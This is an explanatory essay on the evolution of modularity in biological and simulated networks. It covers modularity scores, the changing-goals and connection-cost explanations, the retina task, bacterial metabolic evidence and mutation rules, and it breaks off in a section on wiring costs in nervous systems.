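# Why modularity evolves: changing goals, connection costs, and whether either explanation applies to neural networks trained by gradient descent

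## What modularity is and why its evolution needs explaining

In biology, modularity means that a living thing consists of parts that function mostly on their own and depend only loosely on one another. A kidney, for example, exchanges matter with the rest of the body through a few vessels, which is why surgeons can transplant one. Nervous systems also have specialised regions, and *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (Lorenz, Jeng and Deem, 2012) traces the same pattern from proteins and genes up to food webs. Bacterial gene circuits are modular too. *Detecting Communities Based on Network Topology* applied a clustering algorithm to a map of gene regulation in the gut bacterium *E. coli*, with 423 operons (sets of genes that the cell reads out together) and 519 regulatory links. The clusters matched biological functions. One group of seven operons was rich in genes for making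 the amino acid arginine, and in another, 22 of 23 genes took part in sulphur metabolism.

Simulated evolution usually produces networks that are not modular. An evolutionary algorithm searches by keeping a population of candidates, mutating them at random and copying the fittest. When the task stays the same throughout, the resulting networks tend to work well but have every part connected to every other. Starting with a modular network does not help much, because, as Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007) note in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, it soon gains connections that raise its fitness but make it less modular.

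Part of the reason is sheer numbers. Tangled solutions are usually far more common than modular ones and sometimes perform better, as Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, point out. Their simplest model has just two connection strengths, x and y, and the goal x + y = 1. Two solutions do without one of the connections: (1, 0) and (0, 1). Every other point on the line uses both, and populations whose mutations add random amounts to x or y spread out along the whole line. (Mutations that multiply x and y by random amounts do gather near the two tidy ends, so the tangle depends partly on how the simulation mutates.)

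Few of the possible solutions are modular, and a fixed goal does not favour those that are, yet organisms are full of modules. Lorenz and colleagues even hold that less modular designs could do most biological jobs better.

### Measuring modularity

A network is a set of nodes and the connections between them. In a gene network the nodes are genes, and a connection means that one gene affects the activity of another; in a nervous system the nodes are neurons. A module is a group of nodes that connect densely to each other and sparsely to the rest of the network.

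A network is sparse if it has few of its possible connections, which is different from being modular. Biological networks are very sparse. According to Friedlander and colleagues, fewer than 1% of the possible interactions exist in the gene-regulation networks of bacteria and yeast. A modular network has to be fairly sparse, since it has few connections between its modules, but a sparse network need not be modular. In a star network, for example, one hub connects to 99 other nodes, which connect to nothing else. This network has only 99 of 4,950 possible connections, or 2%, but it has no modules, because any group of nodes that leaves out the hub contains no connections.

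The standard measure of modularity is a score, Q, that the physicists Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced in 2004. It applies to a particular way of dividing the network into modules:

Q = sum over modules of [l/L − (d/2L)²]

Here l is the number of connections inside the module, L is the number of connections in the whole network, and d is the sum of the degrees of the module's nodes (a node's degree is its number of connections). The first term is the share of all connections that fall inside the module, and the second is roughly the share expected by chance. Every connection has two ends, so the network has 2L ends, and d of them belong to the module's nodes. If the ends were paired at random, both ends of a connection would fall in the module with probability of about (d/2L)². Newman explains in *Modularity and community structure in networks* that the chance term is subtracted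 because having few connections between groups is evidence of structure only if there are fewer than expected by chance.

For example, two triangles joined by a single connection have seven connections in total, so L = 7. Each triangle has three internal connections, and its nodes have degrees 2, 2 and 3, so l = 3 and d = 7. If each triangle is treated as a module, it contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.18, and Q is 0.36. If all six nodes are treated as one module, every connection is internal, but this would also be true of randomly placed connections, so Q = 1 − 1 = 0. Dividing the network into three pairs, one made up of the two nodes that join the triangles and the others of the two remaining nodes in each triangle, gives a Q of only 0.08.

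A network's Q is the highest value that any division of it achieves. Results in McDiarmid and Skerman (2025), *Modularity and random graphs*, imply that the star scores 0, as does a network in which every node connects to every other. The paper also shows that a division into k modules cannot score above 1 − 1/k. The maximum for two modules is therefore 0.5, which the two triangles reach only if the bridge between them is removed.

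This makes a raw Q awkward to read. The ceiling varies from network to network, and so does the floor, because even random networks contain chance clumps and score above 0, the sparse ones especially. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon of the Weizmann Institute, in their 2005 paper *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, therefore rescaled it:

Qm = (Q − Qrand) / (Qmax − Qrand)

Qrand is the average Q of comparable random networks, and Qmax is the Q of the most modular network possible. A Qm of 0 means a network is no more modular than chance, and a Qm of 1 means it is as modular as possible. Kashtan and Alon report a Qm of 0.54 for both the gene-regulation network of *E. coli* and the network of neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans*, and 0.58 for a human signalling network, through which cells relay chemical messages.

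The two main groups of experiments on the origin of modularity use different scores, so their figures cannot be compared directly. Kashtan and Alon report Qm, whereas *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) reports Q. A Q of 0.4 would correspond to a Qm of about 0 in a random network, but to a Qm of 1 in a network where no rewiring could raise Q further.

### The retina task

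Both groups tested their ideas on the same small problem. A network receives eight inputs, which stand for the pixels of a simple retina, four on the left and four on the right. Each pixel is on or off, so there are 256 possible images. Certain patterns of four pixels count as an "object", and the list of objects differs slightly between the two sides. In one version of the task the network must output yes when there is an object on the left AND one on the right, and in the other when there is an object on the left OR the right.

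The correct answer for an image depends only on whether the left side holds an object and whether the right side does, and each of these facts depends on just four pixels. A modular network can work out the two facts separately and combine them at the end. Modularity isn't necessary, though, because a network that mixes pixels from both sides in its first layer can also get all 256 images right and earn the same score. The two versions of the task share both subproblems and differ only in the final combination, which makes the task useful for studying a change of goal.

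### How evolution and gradient descent search

Clune and colleagues ran their evolutionary algorithm on the retina task with a population of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations. In the version that rewards performance alone, the program shows each network all 256 images in every generation and records the share it answers correctly. It chooses each parent by drawing two networks at random and taking the one with the higher score. It then copies the parents with mutations. Each copy has a 20% chance of gaining a connection between two randomly chosen nodes in neighbouring layers and a 20% chance of losing one. Each node's threshold, a number added to the sum of its inputs, has a 1 in 24 chance of moving up or down a step. About two connections per network change strength. The program then ranks networks by score to decide which go into the next generation.

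These networks have up to 129 adjustable numbers with five possible values each, which allows up to about 10⁹⁰ combinations, too many for any computer to check. Selection depends only on a network's score, so two networks with the same score are equally likely to be selected, however differently they are wired.

Gradient descent, the method behind nearly all modern artificial neural networks, usually works on a single network. One step begins by running the network on some examples and measuring its error as a single number. The program then calculates, for every weight (the strength of a connection), how fast the error would rise if that weight went up slightly. This rate is the slope of the error with respect to the weight, and the full list of slopes is the gradient. Finally it moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error:

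new weight = old weight − step size × slope

With a step size of 0.1, a weight of 0.50 whose slope is 0.2 becomes 0.48. Each step changes all the weights at once.

Evolution and gradient descent differ in two ways that could matter for modularity. Evolution makes random changes and keeps those that score well, while gradient descent calculates which changes will help. An evolutionary algorithm of this kind also adds and removes whole connections, whereas ordinary gradient descent only changes the strengths of existing ones, and a weight that shrinks rarely reaches exactly zero.

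### Why evolvability is a weak explanation by itself

The obvious explanation for why modularity evolves is that modular organisms adapt faster. Biologists use the term "evolvability" for how quickly a population can adapt to a new task or environment.

The retina task shows why modules should help. Suppose the last node of a network receives two numbers, one for each side, with 1 for "object" and −1 for "no object". It adds them to its threshold and answers yes if the total is 0 or more. With a threshold of −1, it computes the AND version of the task, answering yes when both sides hold an object (1 + 1 − 1 = 1) but not when only one does (1 − 1 − 1 = −1). With a threshold of 0, a single object is enough, so it computes the OR version. A single mutation that raises the threshold by one step can therefore switch the network from the old goal to the new one. A tangled network has no node that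 stands for "object on the left", so it may need many changes at once, and most mutations that improve its behaviour on one side will damage its behaviour on the other.

This advantage appears only when the goal changes, but selection acts on present fitness. While the goal stays the same, the modular network classifies the same images correctly as the non-modular one and leaves no more descendants. In a population of 1,000, a single new variant with no effect on present fitness has about one chance in 1,000 of taking over by luck. If a non-modular variant scores slightly higher, it will spread, and the modular design may be gone by the time the environment changes. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* (Espinosa-Soto, 2018) makes the underlying point that modularity is a property of how a mechanism is arranged rather than what it produces, so it does not raise fitness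 on its own.

Selection for evolvability is therefore indirect. A mutation that alters only evolvability can spread only through the later mutations it makes possible. Wagner judges such selection weaker than selection on immediate effects (*Adaptive evolvability through direct selection instead of indirect, second‐order selection*, 2021). Clune and colleagues also observe that selection for evolvability cannot act until a network is already modular enough to adapt faster, so it does not explain how the first modules arose.

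Selection for the ability to adapt in the future is weak but not absent. The 2026 review *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an experiment in which Barnett and colleagues (2025) forced populations of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to switch back and forth between two ecological states. One lineage evolved a short repeated stretch of DNA in a regulatory gene. The repeat mutated very easily and worked as a reversible switch, so the bacteria could adapt again and again. Selection favoured the repeat even though its benefit came from later mutations. However, that benefit kept recurring because the experimenters kept changing the environment, which would not happen for an organism whose surroundings stay the same for a very long time.

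An explanation of modularity therefore has to show either that its benefits arrive soon enough for selection to act on them, or that selection favours modules now for some other reason. Kashtan and Alon proposed that modules evolve when goals change often but keep the same subgoals, because networks that can recombine their parts then gain an advantage within a few generations. Clune, Mouret and Lipson proposed instead that connections themselves reduce fitness, so selection acts against them immediately and modules appear as a by-product.

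## The case for changing goals: Kashtan and Alon

Kashtan and Alon tested their idea in 2005 on simulated logic circuits as well as on the retina task. They built the circuits from NAND gates. A NAND gate takes two inputs and outputs 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise, and with enough of them a circuit can compute any logical function. The goal was to compute

(X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W)

where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A circuit's fitness depended on how many of the 16 possible inputs it got right, with a penalty for using more than ten gates.

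When this goal stayed fixed, 36 of 50 runs produced a circuit that worked perfectly. These circuits were barely more modular than random ones, with a Qm of 0.12. In another set of runs, the AND in the middle changed to an OR and back again every 20 generations. All 50 of these runs succeeded, and Qm rose to 0.54. The circuits typically had one module for X XOR Y, another for Z XOR W and a third that combined the two results. Fitness dropped at each switch because the circuits were still computing the old function, but a few mutations to the wiring restored it within about five generations.

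The retina task gave a smaller effect in the same direction. Neural networks had a Qm of 0.15 when they evolved under a fixed goal and 0.35 when the goal alternated between the AND and OR versions. Switching between random goals that shared no subgoals did not produce modules. A 2022 attempt to replicate Kashtan and Alon's effect failed.

### Why switching produces modules

Every possible circuit can be pictured as a point, with neighbouring points one mutation apart. Many circuits solve the AND version, but most of them are many mutations away from any circuit that solves the OR version. Modular circuits, like modular retina networks, are only a few mutations away. When the goal switches, the circuits closest to a new solution reach it first, and their descendants take over. The goal switches back twenty generations later and the process repeats, so the ability to adapt is useful soon enough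 for selection to favour it. Kashtan and Alon concluded that repeated switching seems to guide the population to a region where solutions to both goals lie close together, and that this region seems to consist of modular networks.

Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, reduced the process to equations that they could solve exactly. In the simplest version, an organism turns two inputs into two outputs using four connection strengths:

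output 1 = a × input 1 + b × input 2

output 2 = c × input 1 + d × input 2

The organism is modular if b and c are zero, because each output then depends on only one input. Its fitness is

fitness = constant − squared error − ε(a² + b² + c² + d²)

where ε is a small number, so accuracy matters much more than the cost of the connections.

Suppose the inputs (1, 1) should give the outputs (1, 1). Any organism with a + b = 1 and c + d = 1 meets this goal perfectly. The one with the lowest penalty has all four strengths at ½, since their squares add up to 1. The squares add up to 2 in the modular solution (a = d = 1, b = c = 0), so a fixed goal leads to a non-modular organism.

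Now suppose the goal changes, so that the inputs (1, −1) should give (1, −1). This requires a − b = 1 and d − c = 1. In the model, evolution always moves in the direction that increases fitness fastest, which here means raising a and lowering b by equal amounts, and doing the same with d and c. Starting with all four at ½, the organism ends up very close to a = d = 1 and b = c = 0, which is the modular solution. This solution also meets the original goal, so when the goal switches back, the organism is already well adapted.

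The example is easier than the circuit task in one respect, because a single organism can satisfy both goals, while no circuit can compute the AND and OR versions at once. Kashtan and colleagues therefore also studied pairs of goals whose modular solutions differ slightly. The organism still became modular, then moved back and forth between the two solutions.

The model also explains why random goals fail. With three or more inputs, two random goals usually have no solution in common, and the organism ends up somewhere between them and does badly at both. Occasionally two random goals share a non-modular solution, and switching between them then leads evolution to it.

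Switching also made evolution faster, which fits the higher success rate in the circuit runs. Under a fixed goal, the organism in the model quickly reaches the line of perfect solutions, but then takes a time proportional to 1/ε to move along it to the solution with the lowest cost. Switching goals removes this slow stage. In simulations of logic circuits, the speedup was larger for harder goals. If one goal took ten times as long to solve as another when fixed, its speedup from switching was about five times as large.

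In *Facilitated Variation*, a 2008 follow-up, Parter, Kashtan and Alon found that networks that evolved this way also adapted readily to new goals if these combined the same kinds of subgoals as the old ones. A small mutation at certain positions in their genomes changed one module a great deal and left the others almost unchanged.

### What happens when the goals stop changing

When Kashtan and Alon took circuits that had become modular under switching goals and held the goal fixed, the circuits lost their modularity within tens of generations. This supports the claim that continuing change keeps modules in place, but the scoring made the loss more likely. Every gate above the tenth reduced a circuit's fitness, and the modular circuits usually had eleven. A non-modular circuit with ten gates could do the same job and score higher, so selection favoured replacing the modular ones.

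A small penalty of this kind can have a large effect. In later circuit experiments, *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* (Kashtan, Parter and colleagues, 2009) subtracted 0.05 from a circuit's fitness for each extra gate and made its chance of becoming a parent proportional to e^(30 × fitness). A circuit that worked perfectly but had one extra gate was therefore about 4.5 times less likely to reproduce than a perfect circuit without it.

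Modularity also decays in the solvable model when the goal stops changing, again because of cost. The modular solution has twice the cost of the tangled one, so the organism slowly moves towards the tangled one. If ε were zero, it would stay at the modular solution.

The decay test therefore shows that modules disappear quickly when a non-modular design is slightly fitter, but not how quickly they would disappear if both designs were equally fit and only random mutation could break them up. The penalty does make the main result more impressive, since modules evolved under switching goals despite needing an extra gate.

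### Could gene duplication produce modules without selection?

Other researchers have argued that modules can arise without changing goals, or any selection at all. Cells sometimes accidentally duplicate a gene when copying their DNA. The new copy starts with the same connections as the original, and later mutations remove some of these and add others. After many rounds of duplication and mutation, the network contains families of related genes that share many of their connections.

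Solé and Fernández (2003) simulated this process in *Modularity "for free" in genome architecture?*. They found that modules appeared as a by-product when the rates of gaining and losing connections put the network close to a sharp transition between almost everything being connected and the network breaking apart. Solé and Valverde later made a similar argument about networks of interacting proteins.

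Kashtan and Alon object to accounts of this kind because duplication does not explain why modules persist. Their simulations suggest that selection under a fixed goal will remove modularity even from a network that starts out modular. Solé and Fernández's networks have no function, so selection cannot do this to them. The objection is reasonable, but it depends on non-modular designs being fitter, which the gate penalty guaranteed in the decay test. Duplication could also supply the first modules, and changing goals could then preserve them.

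### The evidence from bacteria

If changing goals produce modules, organisms from variable environments should be more modular than organisms from stable ones. Bacteria are well suited to testing this because biologists have reconstructed the metabolic networks of many species from their genomes. In these networks, the nodes are usually chemicals, and a link between two of them means that a reaction turns one into the other.

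Parter, Kashtan and Alon made this comparison in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*. They grouped 117 species into six classes of habitat, ranked from least to most variable. The least variable class contained 35 species that cannot live apart from a host, and the most variable contained three that live in soil. Modularity increased with habitat variability, with a correlation of 0.63.

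Bacteria from variable habitats also have larger networks, so size could explain the correlation. The correlation was still 0.59 when Parter and colleagues shrank every network to 60 nodes, but it fell to 0.24 when they instead removed the effect of size statistically. That was still unlikely to be due to chance, but it means that habitat accounted for only about 6% of the remaining variation in modularity.

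They also describe a case in which modules seem to have merged. *E. coli*, which moves between the gut and the outside world, has separate pathways for making the amino acid histidine and for making purines, which are components of DNA. Both pathways produce a chemical called AICAR. *Buchnera*, a related bacterium, lives inside aphids and supplies them with amino acids, so it always has to make histidine. Its purine pathway relies on AICAR from the histidine pathway, and the two have partly merged. The theory predicts such merging when a goal stops changing, although this is only one example.

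#### Other explanations for the correlation

The correlation does not show that variable habitats cause modularity. Zhou and Nakhleh (2012) pointed out in *Convergent evolution of modularity in metabolic networks through different community structures* that species that are already modular may adapt more easily and so spread into more habitats. They did not test this idea, but they examined the effect of size in 1,021 species.

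Zhou and Nakhleh mostly used networks in which the nodes are enzymes, the proteins that carry out the reactions. The number of enzymes had a correlation of 0.85 with modularity, even after the usual correction for size. They then compared species with similar numbers of enzymes, which they could do for 16 size groups. Habitat made a significant difference in only four of these groups. Chance alone would produce about one, so habitat may still have some effect, but most of its apparent relationship with modularity came from size. When they used networks of chemicals, as Parter and colleagues had, they found no clear relationship between habitat and modularity.

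In *Environmental versatility promotes modularity in genome-scale metabolic networks*, Samal, Wagner and Martin (2011) studied artificial networks that all had 831 reactions, the same number as their model of *E. coli*, so size cannot explain their results. Starting from a network that could support life on a given set of foods, their program repeatedly made small random changes and kept those that left the network viable. They sampled 1,000 networks this way for each set of foods, which ranged from a single carbon source to 89. They counted reactions as a module if their rates could change only in fixed proportion to one another, as in a pathway where each step feeds the next.

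Networks that could live on more foods had more modules. The extra modules were mostly short pathways that processed the additional foods, such as the sugars fucose and rhamnose. No goal changed in these simulations, and nothing selected for the ability to adapt. Modularity was a by-product of having to handle many foods, because most networks that can do this are modular.

This explanation may be incomplete. The *E. coli* network had more reactions in modules than about 97% of the random networks that could live on all 89 foods. Samal and colleagues suggest that this could reflect a history of adaptation, or that *E. coli* may be more versatile than their simulations allowed for, since it can also use various sources of nitrogen and sulphur.

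Their result shows that the bacterial evidence does not fully match Kashtan and Alon's theory. The simulated circuits had to mutate every time the goal changed, but *E. coli* can respond to a change in its food by turning pathways on or off, without mutating. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010) proposed an explanation that fits this situation better. When one genome has to produce different patterns of gene activity in different conditions, modules allow it to gain a new pattern without disrupting the old ones. They suggest that this might apply to bacteria as well as to animals and plants.

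#### The correlation disappears with better data

A more basic objection is that the original correlation may not be real. Takemoto (2013), in *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, repeated the analysis on 115 of the same species, using the same habitat classes. The correlation was 0.31 with an early version of the metabolic reaction database, but −0.03, effectively zero, with a newer, more complete version.

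Since he used the same method both times, the difference must come from the data. The update added an average of 59% more chemicals and 69% more links to the networks. In bacteria from variable habitats, many of the new links joined chemicals already in the network, which tends to blur the boundaries between modules. In bacteria that depend on a host, the new links more often came with new chemicals, as parts of whole pathways that had been missing. Takemoto suggests that this is why modularity fell most in the species from variable habitats, which removed the correlation.

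The evidence for a related theory also weakened. In the model in *Spontaneous Emergence of Modularity in a Model of Evolving Individuals* (2009), modules evolve when a changing environment combines with horizontal gene transfer, in which organisms acquire genes from organisms other than their parents. Takemoto found that bacteria with more gene transfer were more modular in the old data (a correlation of 0.41), but in the new data the correlation was only 0.15, which could easily be due to chance.

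He did find differences linked to temperature and oxygen. Bacteria from extremely hot places had less modular networks. Takemoto and Borjigin had earlier found that in archaea, a separate group of single-celled organisms, temperature and other growth conditions were linked to modularity but habitat variability was not. Takemoto also found that bacteria that need oxygen were slightly less modular than those that live without it, whereas Zhou and Nakhleh found the opposite in their enzyme networks. If the direction of an effect can depend on what counts as a node, none of these correlations is strong evidence for a theory of how modules evolved.

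Takemoto leaves open the possibility that habitat has an effect. The six broad habitat classes measure environmental variation only crudely, and they don't show whether an environment varies in the way the theory requires. A soil bacterium, for example, might face new combinations of familiar problems, or problems that have little in common. The bacterial data were once the best evidence for Kashtan and Alon's theory outside simulations, but they now give it little support.

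### How often do natural environments change in this way?

The theory works only if natural goals keep recombining the same subgoals. Some environments seem to fit. Kashtan and colleagues give the example of the Glanville fritillary, a butterfly that lives in small, scattered populations in Finnish meadows. Its caterpillars feed on two main species of plant and have two main types of parasite, and both vary from meadow to meadow. If coping with each plant and each parasite counts as a subgoal, different meadows combine the same subgoals differently.

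Local populations of the butterfly often die out, and migrants from other meadows replace them. Kashtan and colleagues simulated a similar situation with logic circuits in four places, each with its own combination of shared subgoals. Without extinctions, the circuits in each place specialised and had a Qm of only 0.16. When one of the four populations died out every 100 generations, Qm rose to 0.40. Extinctions had no such effect when all four places had the same goal. They raised Qm when the goals differed because the surviving lineages were mostly those that had moved into newly emptied places, about once every 260 generations, and so kept facing new goals even though no place ever changed. Environments that differ from place to place can therefore have the same effect as environments that change over time, which makes the theory more widely applicable.

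Modularity also depends on how fast goals change. If they change too slowly, a population has time to settle into a non-modular solution, and if they change too fast, it cannot adapt before the next switch. In the extinction experiments, modularity was highest with an extinction about every 20 generations and declined gradually as extinctions became rarer, though it stayed high across a roughly thousandfold range of rates. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, describe the effect as more fragile because it appears only at certain rates of change, as Clune and colleagues found when comparing it with connection costs, and can fail in other kinds of network.

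*Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports one such failure in simulated gene networks of hosts and parasites that evolve in response to each other. The hosts' target kept alternating, but modularity did not increase under any settings, even when only half of the genes involved had a changing target.

Ellefsen and colleagues also point out that it is unclear how many natural environments change modularly. The right speed of change is just as uncertain because it depends on generation length. Twenty generations take less than a day for a bacterium that divides every hour, but 20 years for an animal that breeds once a year and then dies. The same environment could therefore change at a suitable speed for one species and far too slowly or quickly for another.

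## The case for connection costs: Clune, Mouret and Lipson

The body has to build and maintain the connections in a nervous system and supply energy for their signals, and long connections also cause delays. Neuroscientists since Santiago Ramón y Cajal in 1899 have suggested that selection to reduce these connection costs might produce modules as a side effect. Clune and colleagues were the first to test this idea on evolving networks.

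Clune, Mouret and Lipson used the AND version of the retina task and never changed it. They ran evolution 50 times, for 25,000 generations each, selecting for performance alone, and another 50 times selecting for low connection cost as well. A network's cost was the sum of the squared lengths of its connections. The pixels and the output had fixed positions, and the program placed the other nodes where they minimized this sum.

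Performance mattered more than connection cost. The program factored in connection cost in only 25% of its comparisons between networks, and even then a network with a lower cost could not win outright if it made more mistakes. But between two equally accurate networks, the one with the lower cost had an immediate advantage.

| | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
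| Median modularity score (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs that separated left pixels from right | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with a node for each subproblem | 0% | 39% |
| Median share of images answered correctly | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| Median generations to adapt from AND to OR | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from OR to AND | 222.5 | 12 |

For the second row, Clune, Mouret and Lipson split the best network of each run into the two modules that gave the highest Q, then checked whether the left and right pixels were in different modules. The third row counts networks in which one node perfectly computed the answer to the left-hand question and another computed the answer to the right-hand one.

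Adding a connection cost improved performance, even though the networks then had to meet a second demand. Without the cost, the typical network still got about five of the 256 images wrong. Clune and colleagues suggest that a network with fewer connections has fewer parameters to get right, and that mutations do less damage when their effects stay within one module.

The last two rows come from a separate test. It began with 50 perfect networks from each condition, which took 110 runs to collect with a connection cost and 320 without. Each network then had to adapt to the other version of the task, and those that had evolved with the cost adapted about 20 times faster.

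### Why the cheapest networks are modular

To explain these results, Clune and colleagues mapped the possible networks by cost and modularity. They used a search algorithm that rewarded networks for performing well and for being unlike those it had already found. For each combination of cost and modularity, the map recorded the best performance the search found.

Networks with perfect performance appeared across the whole map, including many with high connection costs and little modularity, so selection for performance alone should not favour modules. Below a certain cost, perfect networks tended to be more modular the lower their cost, and those with the lowest costs were highly modular. Many of the runs with a connection cost ended in this low-cost, highly modular corner of the map, and none of the runs without one did. This is unsurprising, since a network that combines the two sides only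 at the end can do without any earlier connections between them.

The way cost was measured could have produced this result by itself. Pixels on the left are close together, so a penalty on length discourages connections between the two sides whether or not the task has two parts. Two controls are evidence against this. Modularity and performance also rose when the cost was the number of connections, and when the program shuffled the positions of the pixels. With shuffled pixels, Q was 0.35, which was not significantly different from the original result.

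Other controls ruled out simpler causes. Replacing the cost with a random number did not have the same effect, so the benefit did not come merely from having a second objective. When mutations removed connections ten times as often as they added them, but connections had no cost, the networks kept just as many connections and did not become modular.

A connection cost also raised Q on a task with no separate parts, detecting whether any four pixels were on. Modules have no obvious use in this task, so the rise is awkward for the theory, although it was smaller than on the normal retina task.

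### Costs and changing goals compared

Clune and colleagues also switched the goal between AND and OR at various rates. This raised modularity in their networks, so another group has observed Kashtan and Alon's effect, although a 2022 replication failed. With a fixed goal, a connection cost produced about as much modularity as switching at the most effective rate, and more than slow switching. Modularity was highest when they combined the two.

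They therefore see the two explanations as compatible. Connection costs could create the first modules, which selection for evolvability cannot do by itself, and selection for evolvability could then add to them. The combined experiment fits this proposal but does not test the order of events, because both pressures acted together.

### Do sparse networks only look modular?

The increase in Q may be partly an artefact of the score, because the best division of a random network can pick out clumps that arose by chance. In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral consider 200 nodes, where each pair has a 2% chance of being connected. An arbitrary division into seven equal groups gives about 8 connections within each group, while the best division finds groups with about 36.

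Espinosa-Soto measured how much stronger this effect is in sparse networks. He generated thousands of random ten-node networks. Those with 20 connections had an average Q of 0.278, and those with 50 averaged 0.135, although neither kind had real modules. The difference disappeared when he compared each network with random networks that had the same number of connections.

Selection for low connection cost removes connections, which would raise Q even if the remaining connections were random. The raw scores of 0.42 and 0.18 do not show how much of the difference came from this effect. It may also explain why Q rose on the task with no separate parts.

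Chance clumping cannot easily explain the split between left and right pixels, because there are 35 ways to divide eight pixels into two groups of four and only one matches the task. A penalty on connection length makes that division more likely, since neighbouring pixels tend to share connections. The better evidence is therefore that 39% of the networks had a node for each subproblem, which depends on what the nodes compute and not on the modularity score Q. Connection costs produced working modules in a good share of runs, but the raw scores probably exaggerate how much they increased modularity.

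Espinosa-Soto also checked whether sparseness could account for the modularity of real gene networks. He collected 12 networks, with 5 to 94 nodes each, that control development in systems ranging from flower organs in the plant *Arabidopsis* to immune cells in mammals. All 12 were more modular than the average random network with the same connectivity. If each were equally likely to fall above or below that average, this would happen by chance about once in 4,000 times.

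The margins varied widely. A sea urchin network had a Q of 0.531, against 0.358 for its random counterparts, while a network for the development of B cells (a type of immune cell) had 0.381 against 0.366. Six of the 12 networks were less than two standard deviations above the random average. Sparseness alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the modularity of these networks, but it accounts for most of their raw Q.

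### Sparseness without a connection cost

Espinosa-Soto then tested the effect of sparseness in simulated gene networks. Each had ten genes that switched one another on or off until they settled into a stable pattern of activity. Selection first favoured networks that produced one pattern, and later those that could produce this pattern from some starting conditions and a second pattern from others. The two patterns matched in half the genes and differed in the rest.

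In this situation, connections between the two groups of genes make it harder for one group to change while the other stays the same, because whether a gene changes tends to depend on whether its regulators do. Selection removed many of these connections, and the two groups became modules.

Espinosa-Soto varied sparseness by changing how readily mutations added connections. The networks ended up with between about 20 and 70 of their 100 possible connections. Modules evolved even in the densest networks, but modularity increased more in the sparser ones. When selection favoured only one pattern, sparser networks were no more modular than random ones. He concluded that sparseness is neither necessary nor sufficient for modularity, but that it strengthens other causes.

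This conclusion is less damaging to the theory of connection costs than it may seem. His networks were sparse because of how they mutated, and having fewer connections gave them no advantage. A connection cost favours whichever networks do the job with the fewest connections. This difference mattered in the retina experiments, where a cost produced modules but frequent removal of connections by mutation did not.

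The two sets of results also agree that the task must have parts that benefit from separation. The retina task has two such parts even when it never changes, but a single pattern of gene activity may have none. Espinosa-Soto cites the retina result as a case where selection for more than one function produces modules.

Selection for additional activity patterns is thus a third explanation, which needs neither changing goals nor costly connections. In the original simulations from *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner found that modules lasted for at least 10,000 generations while selection continued to favour both patterns, whereas Kashtan and Alon's disappeared soon after the goal stopped changing. Adding a third pattern increased modularity further. Modularity did not increase when every gene had to change between the two patterns, which supports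 the idea that modules evolve to keep the genes that change and the genes that stay the same from interfering with each other.

The modules also made later evolution easier. Networks that had evolved to produce three patterns evolved a fourth much faster when the new pattern combined existing states of two modules than when it was random. This is the kind of evolvability that Kashtan and Alon sought to explain, but here it arose as a by-product.

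### Modules from the way mutations work

Friedlander and colleagues, who included Alon, obtained modules with a fixed goal and no connection cost by changing only how mutations worked. In their model, signals affect a middle layer of proteins called transcription factors, which in turn affect genes. A matrix B contains the strengths of the connections from signals to transcription factors, and a matrix A contains those from transcription factors to genes. Multiplying the two gives the overall effect of each signal on each gene, and evolution has to make this match a goal matrix G:

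AB = G

Fitness is the negative of the squared error, summed over all the entries of AB − G.

The simplest modular goal is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each signal must then affect one gene and no others. A modular solution uses a separate transcription factor for each signal, so A and B are also diagonal. However, any invertible matrix A meets the goal if B is its inverse. With two signals and two genes, for example, this tangled pair works perfectly:

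A = [1 1; 1 2] and B = [2 −1; −1 1]

A semicolon separates the rows. Every signal affects both transcription factors and every transcription factor affects both genes, but the unwanted effects cancel out. There are infinitely many solutions of this kind, and the modular ones are a vanishingly small share of all solutions.

Most simulations mutate a connection by adding a random number to its strength. Friedlander and colleagues found that this produced accurate but non-modular networks, while multiplying the strength by a random number produced networks that were both accurate and modular. Multiplying a strength of 0.001 by 0.5 or 1.5 leaves it tiny, whereas adding 0.05 makes it 51 times as large. Under multiplication, weak connections therefore tend to stay weak, and populations collect near solutions with as many near-zero strengths as possible.

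Multiplicative mutations produced sparse networks for any goal, but modular ones only when the goal was modular. This matches Espinosa-Soto's finding that sparseness is not enough for modularity. Multiplicative mutations are also arguably more realistic. A mutation roughly adds to or subtracts from the energy with which molecules bind, and the strength of their interaction depends exponentially on this energy, so the mutation multiplies the strength.

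The mechanism works only if selection is not too strict; otherwise, populations cannot escape from tangled solutions. Mutations that add random numbers can also produce sparse networks if connection strengths cannot be negative. Experiments on organisms are unlikely to settle how much the mutation rule matters, because biologists cannot make real mutations additive for comparison. Friedlander and colleagues expect their mechanism to strengthen the effects of both connection costs and changing goals. The mechanism also weakens the argument that modular gene networks must be evidence of either one, since ordinary mutation might produce them when the goal is modular.

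### Are connections costly outside the nervous system?

Evidence for connection costs is strongest in nervous systems, where many studies have found that the placement of neurons keeps wiring short. But connection costs only partly explain how nervous systems are wired. According to the review *Prefrontal connectomics*, the nervous systems of roundworms, mice, macaques and humans all have more long connections than they would if their wiring were as short as possible.

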